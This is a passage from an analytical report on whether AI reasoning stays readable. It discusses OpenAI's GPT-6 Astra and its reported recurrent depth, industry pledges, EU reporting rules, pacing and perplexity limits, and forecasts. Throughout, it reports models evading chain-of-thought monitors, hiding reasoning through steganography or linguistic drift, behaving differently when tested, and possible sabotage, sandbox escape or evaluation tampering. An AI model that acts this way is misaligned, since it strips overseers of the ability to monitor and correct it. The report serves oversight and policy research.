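OpenAI has not said publicly why it adopted the technique, so the claim that commercial pressure drove it is an inference, though a plausible one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the announcement of Astra's successor, advertises better results with fewer output tokens and compares the model's costs with those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra's token prices are 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, and it used 22% fewer output tokens on one OpenAI test of professional work. Output that cost $1 on that test with the old model would cost about 62 cents with the new one (0.8 × 0.78). A company that competes this way has a reason to want models that write less, whatever it thinks about monitoring.

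Other evidence suggests that OpenAI will make some sacrifices for oversight. According to the system card, OpenAI monitors every deployment of Astra that uses tools, at "significant compute cost". If Pachocki and his colleagues are right, OpenAI also used fewer loops than it could have. It may have given up little performance by doing so, since small looped models often stop improving after a few loops. OpenAI might have used the same number of loops even if it had no interest in monitoring.

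No rival was known to have put recurrent depth in a frontier model before OpenAI did, so Astra does not show the kind of race that Kokotajlo predicted in 2025, in which companies abandon text because a competitor already has. In terms of the two-developer game, OpenAI took a small step while others apparently stayed where they were. A developer would do that if it saw an advantage in moving first or thought the step too small to count as abandoning text.

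### Astra's successors

OpenAI didn't release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives it as an example of a model held back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI also writes in the post that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, but it doesn't connect its decision on GPT-6.1 to a monitorability result.

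OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, whose *GPT-6.2 System Card* is dated 17 November 2026. The model evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Zvi adds that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. He thinks people should have expected this further decline in monitorability, and that OpenAI has no plan to reverse it.

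The stakes had also risen, because GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its risk framework. That category covers how far a model could speed up AI research. Zvi notes that OpenAI's list of threats includes a model corrupting research or evaluations in ways that look like ordinary work. This kind of misbehaviour is the hardest to detect from a model's actions alone.

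The second decline, within three months of the first, fits the view that chains of thought can become less readable without anyone deciding that they should. OpenAI had publicly committed to preserving monitorability and was measuring it, but still released a model that was harder to monitor in some respects. The decline could also have happened because OpenAI increased the number of recurrent loops. Knowing GPT-6.2's recurrent depth would help to separate these explanations.

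### Whether rivals have followed

Several experts who spoke to Kahn were worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning.

Anyone can check whether an open-weight model uses recurrent depth, because the published files show how many layers the model has and whether it reuses them. So far, open-weight models show little sign of a switch to recurrent depth beyond the milder recurrence in Kimi K3. The depths that Sheffield and colleagues calculated don't suggest heavy looping, and the looped models that researchers have published remain small. However, research on looped models grew quickly in the second half of 2026, and a large model takes months to train, so models designed after the leak may not have appeared yet.

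There is no public evidence comparable to the Astra leak that Anthropic or Google has adopted recurrent depth. That is weak evidence that they haven't, since neither publishes the full design of its frontier models and OpenAI's use became known only because someone talked to a reporter. Some of their researchers would object. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another signatory of the 2025 appeal, wrote after the leak that losing the chain of thought would be a major tragedy. He wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he feared that developers would gradually move to a large number of loops.

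## Whether pledges, disclosure or law can hold developers to readable reasoning

Outsiders could not settle the argument over Astra because only OpenAI knows how the model works, and it was free to keep the details private. If competition is drawing developers away from reasoning in text, as in the two-developer game, a remedy has to change what a company gains by switching, or at least show its rivals that it has not switched. The table lists the main measures proposed, roughly in order of how much they would restrict a developer.

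| Instrument | What it binds | Who can check | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry norms and company pledges | How a company trains and designs models, with exceptions | Mostly the company itself | Reputation |
| Published opaque serial depth (proposed) | What a company reports | Anyone, for open-weight models; otherwise someone with inside access | Reputation, and legal trouble if a false figure misleads investors |
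| EU code of practice | What a signatory reports to the regulator | The EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
| Shared limits on training (proposed) | How far a company may train | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |

### Pledges and their exceptions

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published an issue brief on 27 January 2026 that is also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The Forum asks developers to create monitorability tests and report the results, and to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". It also asks them to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial problems, and to treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and designs. The request about architecture goes further than the 2025 position paper, which asked companies only to weigh a change in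 architecture and document it.

The wording leaves companies a lot of room. The Forum qualifies its advice on both training and architecture with "all else equal", and says other considerations may override several of its recommendations. For instance, a company might grade each step of a model's reasoning to make the model safer, even if that made the reasoning harder to monitor. The Forum gives an easy example of a change to refuse, one that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. It gives no advice on changes that bring a large gain in capability and an uncertain loss of legibility, which a company under competitive pressure is more likely to face.

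The Forum also "refrain[s] from recommending" that companies publish raw chains of thought, because an audience would give companies a reason to tidy up the text, but it does not advise against publication. If the reasoning is not published, outsiders have to rely on the company's own scores to learn whether it is getting worse.

Astra shows how hard it would be to tell whether a company had broken these norms. News of its loops came seven months after the brief. A model within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth still needs written reasoning for long problems, so OpenAI can say it followed the Forum's preference. Critics can answer that a model without loops would have needed written reasoning more, and the Forum set no numerical threshold that could settle the dispute.

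The companies' own statements are no firmer. OpenAI aims to avoid only strong and direct training pressure on chains of thought. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025 that automatic monitoring of a model's explicit reasoning was a plausible safeguard against deceptive models, and that it might need other safeguards once models could reason in ways people can't monitor. The company was planning for the loss of readable reasoning, not promising to prevent it. When Anthropic discovers that it has trained on the chain of thought, it treats this as an error, and it has had to report such errors.

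### When companies graded reasoning by accident

OpenAI found the accidental grading mentioned earlier by building a system that detects training on chains of thought and applying it to past training runs. Redwood Research reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. At Anthropic, the reasoning of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was visible in 8% of RL episodes.

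OpenAI argued that the exposure did little harm, mainly because graders with access to the reasoning gave much the same rewards as graders without it, and because monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood's reviewer, who saw a draft, judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused about deploying these models.

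The rest of the concern was that training might suppress rare remarks. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts the faulty grader scored, and the grader lowered the reward only in those cases, the penalty would affect 15 in every million attempts overall (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). Average rewards and monitorability scores would hardly change, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning it. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed such remarks at perhaps 3%.

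OpenAI's comparison of graders could not rule this out. Two graders that never see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ, so the comparison would miss a grader that the reasoning swayed in 1% of cases. If the training run covered ten trillion tokens, 1% of 1.5% of it would still be 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI also ran experiments that put even more samples under such pressure, and the properties it measured mostly did not change. But a model might stop making rare confessions long before its reasoning changed in other ways.

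Neither company had decided to abandon its practice, so good faith was not enough to keep the pledge. Outsiders could not have discovered the breach, and Redwood could assess it only because OpenAI shared the draft and answered the reviewer's main questions. OpenAI kept the scale of RL secret for commercial reasons, although the reviewer considered it the most important fact missing from the post. The reviewer added that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting its evidence.

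Even if developers never graded chains of thought during training, that would not guarantee readable reasoning. Redwood's reviewer thinks that training on earlier models' outputs, or spillover into the reasoning from rewards for answers, may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. The reviewer therefore thinks campaigners should not focus too heavily on keeping chains of thought out of training.

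### Reporting opaque serial depth

Redwood Research wants companies to report opaque serial depth, which they can calculate before training begins, while changing the design is still cheap. A company gets its monitorability scores only after paying for much of the training, when the cheapest response to a disappointing result is to release the model anyway. The calculation also takes little work, since Redwood believes that existing consumer AI models can produce a reasonable bound from the definition of opaque serial depth and the details of an architecture.

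Companies treat their architectures as trade secrets, but depth reveals less than a full description would. Suppose a company reports a depth of 17,200 for texts of 131,072 tokens. By the approximation given earlier, each pass through a layer adds 82 to that figure if the model's vectors have 4,096 numbers, and 94 if they have 32,768. A competitor could infer that the model makes between 183 and 210 layer passes per token. The competitor could not learn the more valuable secret, whether the model has 200 layers or runs 100 layers twice, because both designs have the same depth.

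A single depth figure could mislead if a company can change the number of loops after training. Redwood thinks the greatest depth used in practice is the most important figure to track, but that the usual range and the greatest depth at which the model would still work well are also useful. That last figure would show whether a model that now runs two loops could later run twenty.

Depth misses other losses of readability besides compressed reasoning. A shallow model may pick up bad habits by learning from a deeper model's outputs, so Redwood suggests that companies flag this kind of training. The measure also wouldn't reveal whether deeply recurrent models had switched from writing to one another in English to exchanging vectors. If OpenAI is right that Astra's decline came mainly from greater capability, a published depth figure would not have predicted most of it. But it would have shown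 in September how much deeper Astra was than the model before it.

A company could also publish a false figure. Anyone can recalculate the depth of an open-weight model, but checking a closed one requires access to the company. Stock-market rules may help a little. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post about the company, points out that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Investors and rivals would have more reason to trust a depth figure in a prospectus than one in a blog post.

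### What Europe requires

In Europe, part of this reporting is already compulsory in practice. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. As Constantin explains, companies that sign submit the monitorability reporting that the 2025 paper asked for to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models.

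Signatories agree to give the AI Office a model report that covers the model's architecture and training in broad terms, its risks, and the reasons for going ahead. They also agree to describe developments that affect whether safeguards work. The code gives the example of a chain of thought that has become less legible to people. A signatory that moved to latent reasoning would therefore find it hard to leave that change out of its report.

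But the code does not require reasoning to stay readable. A company could report that its new model reasons in vectors, explain which other safeguards it relies on, and sell the model as long as it met the Act's requirements on risk. The full report also goes to the regulator, not to competitors. In the version of the two-developer game where each company would keep its model's reasoning in text if it expected the other to, a confidential report does not reassure the other company.

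Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. That might outweigh the savings from a slightly cheaper architecture, but probably not the value of a decisive lead over competitors. These fines are for breaking the Act, for example by withholding information, so a company that truthfully reported a less readable model might owe nothing.

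### Calls for American legislation

In the United States, the debate since September 2026 has been about "pacing", or controlling how fast AI advances. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for it that month and a second part on 30 November. Zvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei named five minimum elements of effective legislation and opposed broad preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Tech Trenches adds that Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which exempts work on alignment, security and safety.

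A waiting period would give testers time to measure a model's monitorability before the model starts producing code and training data for its successor. That could be useful, since OpenAI found that training on model-generated data can make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. But a delay alone would not protect readable reasoning, because a company could still use a model that did badly in those tests.

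Other proposals would slow AI development. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options, the first of which is a compulsory, temporary pause on improving the capabilities of frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The group thinks the US government could already impose this with little preparation. While it lasted, a pause would hold back the move away from reasoning in text as well as other capability improvements.

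Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. They define this work broadly because they would rather count some harmless research than let a company relabel its research to escape the limit. Narrow safety work would not count, so a company could use its remaining computing power to build better monitors. However, the limit could make latent reasoning more attractive. If reasoning in vectors provides more capability per operation than reasoning in text, developers with a fixed amount of computing power have more reason to adopt it.

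A legislature that wanted to keep reasoning in text could cap opaque serial depth. A cap of 40,000 would be more than twice the highest figure for any open-weight reasoning model, leaving ordinary transformers years of room to grow. The earlier example, a model that takes a thousand latent steps, would have 215 times the permitted depth. The cap would prevent the most drastic change, but it would not stop models from reasoning silently as a result of predicting text better.

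Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody yet knows how pacing would work in practice. He expects governments to try it anyway once rapid progress or a series of incidents alarms them, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

### Base-model loss as a limit

OpenAI made the pacing proposal most closely tied to readable reasoning. On 22 November 2026, in the essay that revealed its models' perplexity, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. OpenAI's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Pachocki fears that AI will start to discover better pretraining methods as soon as 2027, and that monitoring will not improve fast enough to keep up.

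Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Pachocki's idea. Leading companies had already agreed in a White House accord to establish safety standards, and Zvi quotes Altman suggesting that discussing perplexity could help them do so. But Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the essay did not announce an agreement between companies or a rule in force. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, but Exame stresses that this range is an extrapolation, not the ceiling he wants. Pachocki did not specify a first limit or what a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring would have to achieve.

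A limit on perplexity, which researchers also call pretraining loss, has one clear advantage for readability. Better text prediction improves a model's silent reasoning, and the limit would slow this effect by restricting how well the model predicts text. Neither a pledge about the chain of thought nor a limit on depth would stop that improvement.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

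The most basic problem is that loss measures only pretraining, while RL can make a model much more capable without changing that loss. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an index that the research group Epoch AI created by combining many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
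|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily manipulate the measure. They could change their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, escaping the limit while giving up almost nothing, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains. For example, OpenAI measures loss on its own code. A company could keep some code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later, so that the base model did badly on the test but the finished product did not. Companies usually have a reason to inflate their benchmark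 scores, but a limit on capability would give them a reason to score badly, and it is harder to prove that a company could have done better.

His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more RL, which he thinks is more likely to produce models with unintended aims. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and, according to 凤凰网, has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also pointed to automated misalignment scores, where lower is better. They fall as Anthropic's pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He cautioned that the newer models are more aware of being tested, which complicates the comparison.

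The push towards RL is the most serious of the three objections for readable reasoning, because RL can make a chain of thought less legible and easier for the model to control. A limit on loss alone would help preserve models' need to write their reasoning down, but it would increase the pressure from RL on what they write. It also would not stop a company from adding latent reasoning after pretraining, as Meta did with COCONUT, because that would not change the base model's loss.

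Kaplan would therefore track more than loss, including the capability of finished models, how well they evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Of these measures, evasion is the closest to the purpose of readable reasoning, which is to let people monitor models. He also supports outside auditors working within companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so the two companies roughly agree in principle, but neither has proposed a number at which a developer would have to stop.

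Laws that apply only above a computing threshold can miss new models. California's 2025 law on frontier models covers only those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than that, and many took far fewer.

### Who could verify an agreement

Anthropic's latest delay is hard for outsiders to check. The company had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November, but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more, so that it could work on security and alignment. Its October filing for investors had also listed a delay of more than a month as a business risk. The blog Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, but objects that all the dates come from Anthropic, that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and that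 Anthropic decides when the work is good enough.

A promise to keep reasoning readable would have the same problem, but outside evaluators with access to a developer's internal information could reduce it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave them data on pretraining, RL and the computing power each used. According to METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal.

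Redaction would matter less for questions with short answers. An evaluator with the same access could confirm a model's depth or loss, or that no grader had seen the chain of thought, and publish only the result. OpenAI has started moving towards this. A notice on the page of Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) announces a pilot towards embedded evaluations with the company, and Zvi, in *AI #197*, describes OpenAI as allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators". These arrangements are voluntary, so unless the law required them, a company could end them just when the answer became embarrassing.

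Companies sometimes match one another's disclosures without a law requiring it. When Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* covered Pachocki's essay, no other company's loss figures were available. Anthropic published its own 12 days after the essay, although Pachocki had acknowledged that such figures show competitors where a company stands. The two sets are hard to compare because companies use different test data and tokenizers. Calculating loss per character instead of per token would remove the tokenizer's effect. Companies could also test their models on the same text, as Microsoft did when it ran its model on OpenAI's data. No frontier company is known to have started a similar exchange on depth, beyond Pachocki's rough comparison with GPT-4.

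### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would not bind Chinese companies or the many developers of open-weight models. Amodei accepts that this limits how far American companies can slow down. He argues that if they give up more than their lead over China, unrestrained Chinese projects will pull ahead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, quotes this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and replies that nobody can say how large a lead would be enough. Nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer, and the policies she reviewed implied that a larger lead is always better. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet commentators keep saying China is about to catch up. Insisting on a sufficient lead first could therefore postpone any limit indefinitely.

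An agreement only to keep reasoning readable would be easier to maintain than a general slowdown. It would restrict only how models reason, so members would fall behind only if abandoning text gave a large advantage, and nobody has shown that it does. Members could also check some of the competitors they fear most. Many leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone could see a sharp rise in a model's depth on the day of release. Members could then decide whether the new design was good enough to justify a response, instead of reacting to a rumour. They could not check closed models from companies outside the agreement in this way, or anything a company used internally before release.

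### Whether other tools could replace text

Some developers might answer that they don't need readable reasoning if they can monitor models in other ways. The Frontier Model Forum's brief allows for this. It recommends preferring architectures that need written reasoning, but only until interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers mean, provides similar insight. In January the Forum judged that interpretability did not yet match chain-of-thought monitoring but might eventually match or exceed it. Pachocki's proposal in November treated a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as a future milestone, which also suggests that none existed yet. OpenAI's study that month noted that monitoring could use a model's actions or internal activations, but that OpenAI had so far also relied on chains of thought.

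Experiments on reading activations have had mixed results. The probes described earlier depended on labelled examples and did not always work on unfamiliar questions. Another approach, the natural language autoencoder, trains a model to translate activations into sentences. These sentences look like a chain of thought, but Redwood Research does not count them as a readable checkpoint once developers have strongly optimised them to carry information about the activations. By then, the sentences may be a code for the activations that happens to use English words.

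Monitors that see only actions already catch many complicated attempts at misbehaviour, but AISI's sandbox tests showed that they can miss simple ones. Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretrained models do more reasoning that never appears in the chain of thought, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its chain of thought better than earlier models. He still believes separate monitoring models can help detect particular kinds of misconduct, such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation, if developers make them proportionately more capable, IT之家 reports. A better monitor can infer more from a model's actions, but not a motive that left no trace in them.

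Companies can also test how models behave before release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. Models increasingly recognise the tests, which might lead them to behave better while they are being watched. But a recent OpenAI study found that models that often reason about being tested obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remain useful for comparing models, but they can overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave. Researchers often check whether a model has recognised a test by looking for remarks about it in the chain of thought, so using these tests as a substitute for readable reasoning still partly depends on being able to read it.

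Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood are trying to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during RL. If that works, developers could correct a bad tendency before a monitor has to catch it. Their framework dates from December 2026, and no company has yet shown that it can replace reading what a model writes.

The companies that would benefit from dropping readable reasoning are also best placed to declare a substitute good enough. The Forum did not say who should judge whether interpretability offers "similar levels of insight", and Pachocki did not say who would certify his milestone. An outside group could examine the evidence before publication and state what it could not rule out. Redwood did this in its review of the accidental grading, which OpenAI invited though no law required it to.

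## How soon readable reasoning may be lost, and how the forecasts have fared

Better monitors and binding rules take time to build, and forecasters disagree about how much time is left. They also disagree about what would count as losing readable reasoning, which can mean any of four events. By December 2026, these events were at different stages.

| Event | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A leading model's written reasoning becomes unreadable | Only in places, as in OpenAI's o3 |
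| Monitors learn less from the reasoning | Yes, with GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| A leading model uses some recurrence | Almost certainly, in GPT-6 Astra |
| A leading model reasons at length in vectors | No known case |

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month account of how AI might develop. In the story's March 2027, an invented company called OpenBrain uses thousands of automated researchers to help it add "neuralese recurrence and memory" to its model's written notes, because vectors carry far more information than words.

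Kokotajlo's team thought real companies had not done this because it slowed training too much for the gain. They expected that to change by April 2027, as techniques improved and post-training became a larger share of training. If it didn't, they thought models might reason in an efficient artificial language, or companies might train models to make their English reasoning look nice, and the scenario would play out in much the same way.

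The forecast date is still a few months away. The full-bandwidth experiments suggest that slow training is becoming less of an obstacle, as the team expected, but no frontier company is known to have made the switch. When the news about Astra broke, Larsen wrote that events were moving faster than the scenario, but Pachocki's reply about Astra's depth later reassured him. The forecast is hard to refute because its fallback options include several kinds of unreadable or misleading text. Kokotajlo's own March 2025 prediction of a race away from readable text covered "the next few years", which have not passed yet either.

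### Markets on latent reasoning

Manifold users bet play money on questions that other users write, and the price gives a probability. One question, *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason?*, requires the best model to compute a vector and run the same weights on it at least once more before writing anything. In November 2025, a user asked whether a design like Huginn's would count, and the question's author, after a quick look, thought it would. The Information reported that Astra's design resembles Huginn's. If the leak is accurate and Astra was the best model at its release, the event happened in September 2026.

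Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, set up stricter markets. One of them, Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?*, is about when at least one of the three to five best models ("SOTA" means state of the art) will have an architecture that lets an activation pass through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without becoming a token. A companion Manifold question, *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?*, applies the same test to all of them. The table gives the prices, all from before the Astra leak.

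| Event | By January 2027 | By January 2028 | By January 2029 | By January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model reasons in latent space (April 2026) | 39% | 57% | 65% | not asked |
| At least one top model uses neuralese (December 2025) | 38% | 54% | 66% | 87% |
| All top models use neuralese (December 2025) | 34% | 55% | 62% | 69% |

The last two rows contradict each other. For January 2028, traders thought it slightly more likely that all top models would use neuralese than that at least one would. Only seven people had traded on one question and two on the other, so the prices reflect a few people's opinions.

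Astra probably doesn't pass Schulz's test, because it runs its layers only a few times per token rather than an arbitrary number of times. It might pass if its loops share storage, but OpenAI hasn't said whether they do.

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If Astra counts for the latent-space question, the 39% scores 0.61² = 0.37. If no model meets Schulz's test by January, the 38% scores 0.38² = 0.14. Traders gave the two events almost the same probability, and whether they did better or worse than always answering 50% depends on the word "arbitrary". The 34% for all top models looks far too high, because there is no public evidence that Anthropic or Google has switched.

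Forecasters on Metaculus, a similar site without betting, have estimated a date instead. In August 2025, the median answer to *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) was 19 June 2027, with a one-in-four chance of a release before 18 September 2026. The median moved to 26 September 2027 by October and to 1 December 2027 by mid-November, a delay of 165 days in about 96 days. The number of forecasters grew from 13 to 49 over the same period, so the shift may only reflect more sceptical newcomers. Astra came out two weeks before the September 2026 date, but OpenAI's researchers deny that it reasons in neuralese, so the forecast remains open.

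Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, tied his question to a capability instead of a date. *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts* concerns the first system that lets companies make as much AI progress in 10 days as they would otherwise make in 300. To count as using text, the system must pass information through text at least once every 100,000 serial operations. Traders on Manifold put the probability that it will primarily use text at 56% in May 2025 and 47% that December.

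Roger treats a large step such as a matrix multiplication as one operation, so his numbers are much smaller than Redwood's for the same model. By his count, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, and a model could loop 250 times before it exceeded the limit. The researcher Geoffrey Irving has called this a poor definition of neuralese. A model could become very hard to monitor at a much lower depth and still count as using text.

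### Markets on unreadable text

Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese" instead of human language* is much broader than its title suggests, because it would probably resolve yes if people could no longer follow the reasoning of a leading model with millions of users, even if that reasoning had started as English and become garbled in training. In February 2026, traders put the chance of this happening by the end of 2030 at 70%. According to *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, o3's strange reasoning had been public since September 2025, but the question was still open. Leaving it open seems right, because much of what o3 wrote was intelligible.

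Schulz wrote separate questions for three ways in which text could hide reasoning:

- In linguistic drift, the model develops a language that nobody could translate without studying many more examples.
- In steganography, it hides the steps that matter inside ordinary text about something else.
- In alien reasoning, it writes normal sentences, but human experts can't follow the concepts.

In each case, the behaviour has to arise from general training or from an effort to improve performance, and it has to make the model more capable. If deleting the strange parts leaves the model just as good, they don't count. This rules out o3's repeated words unless someone shows that they helped. When OpenAI tested Astra for steganography by giving it secret mathematical tasks alongside its main work, a monitor with access to everything noticed every time.

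None of the three is known to have appeared in a leading model. The two traders on Manifold's *By what date will encoded reasoning via alien reasoning be demonstrated* put the chance of a demonstration at 17% by July 2026, which has passed, and 24% by January 2027. Manifold's *By what date will encoded reasoning via linguistic drift be demonstrated* had only one trader in October 2025. With so few traders, these prices are almost no evidence of when either will be demonstrated.

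### Forecasts about monitoring

Zvi Mowshowitz gave the earliest deadline. In September 2026, he wrote that if greater capability alone explained Astra's decline, chain-of-thought monitoring was unlikely to survive another year (to September 2027) without active improvement, and might not last six months (to March 2027). He meant that it would no longer do the job OpenAI relies on it for, which is a matter of degree. One reasonable test is whether a monitor that reads the reasoning still catches more than one that sees only actions.

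Exame reports that in one test, Britain's AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra review records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Plausible reasoning may have made the monitor less suspicious, and models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained the result, and in other experiments reading the reasoning did help. Zvi's forecast has not come true yet, but events since September have moved in the direction he expected.

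The test results in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) bear out the institute's warning in May that oversight was likely to erode. But AISI didn't say by how much or by when, which made the warning easier to get right. OpenAI's forecast in November of a further decline was no more specific.

The speed of the change surprised people. Astra came out only six months after OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Zvi knew of nobody who had predicted a decline as large as Astra's. OpenAI then promised not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment. It gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra crossed it.

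Forecasters also disagree about how soon other monitoring methods could replace reading chains of thought. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted in September 2026 that within a year, monitors based on a model's internals would be at least as good as those that read its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt doubted that strong internals-based methods would work so soon. He added that they could still prove better if chains of thought lost nearly all their value, which would not be reassuring. The forecast can't be judged until September 2027.

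### Extrapolating silent reasoning

If the three-minute no-CoT horizon that Ward and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 keeps doubling about once a year, the horizon after t years is

horizon = 3 × 2ᵗ minutes,

which gives 24 minutes after three years, in 2029. Their own extrapolation is slightly slower, at about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030. The uncertainty in the doubling time makes a large difference over three years.

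| Doubling time | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|
| 167 days (fast end of the 95% interval) | 4.7 hours |
| 373 days (central estimate) | 23 minutes |
| 691 days (slow end) | 9 minutes |

AISI measured Astra at 30.9 minutes, already above the central figure for 2029, but the two measurements may not be comparable. AISI used competition mathematics, which developers train models on heavily, while Ward's team averaged over 43 benchmarks in many subjects. The human baselines also differ. A problem that takes a strong competition student half an hour might take a typical person with a calculator all afternoon, so the same performance could count as a longer horizon on Ward's scale. AISI also warned that memorised answers could have inflated Astra's result.

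The prompt also affects the results. In an earlier study limited to mathematics, Redwood Research put 20 examples in the prompt, which made models less likely to reason when they were supposed to answer at once, so the results were not perfectly comparable with Redwood's previous ones. But AISI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.6 minutes, is close to Ward's for GPT-5.5, so the two scales may not be far apart. Running Astra on Ward's 43 benchmarks would show how much of the jump is specific to mathematics.

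### How much silent reasoning is too much

Schulz proposes a two-part safety argument in which a developer first shows that the model can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would catch any dangerous reasoning in the text. The first part fails once the model can do enough planning silently. To predict when that will happen, we need to know both how much planning models can do silently and how much they need to do harm.

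If the shortest dangerous plan takes a person an hour, models starting from GPT-5.5's three minutes and doubling yearly would reach that length in 4.3 years, in the second half of 2030. Starting from Astra's 30.9 minutes, they would reach it in just under a year, around September 2027. If ten minutes of planning were enough, Astra would already be past the threshold by AISI's measure.

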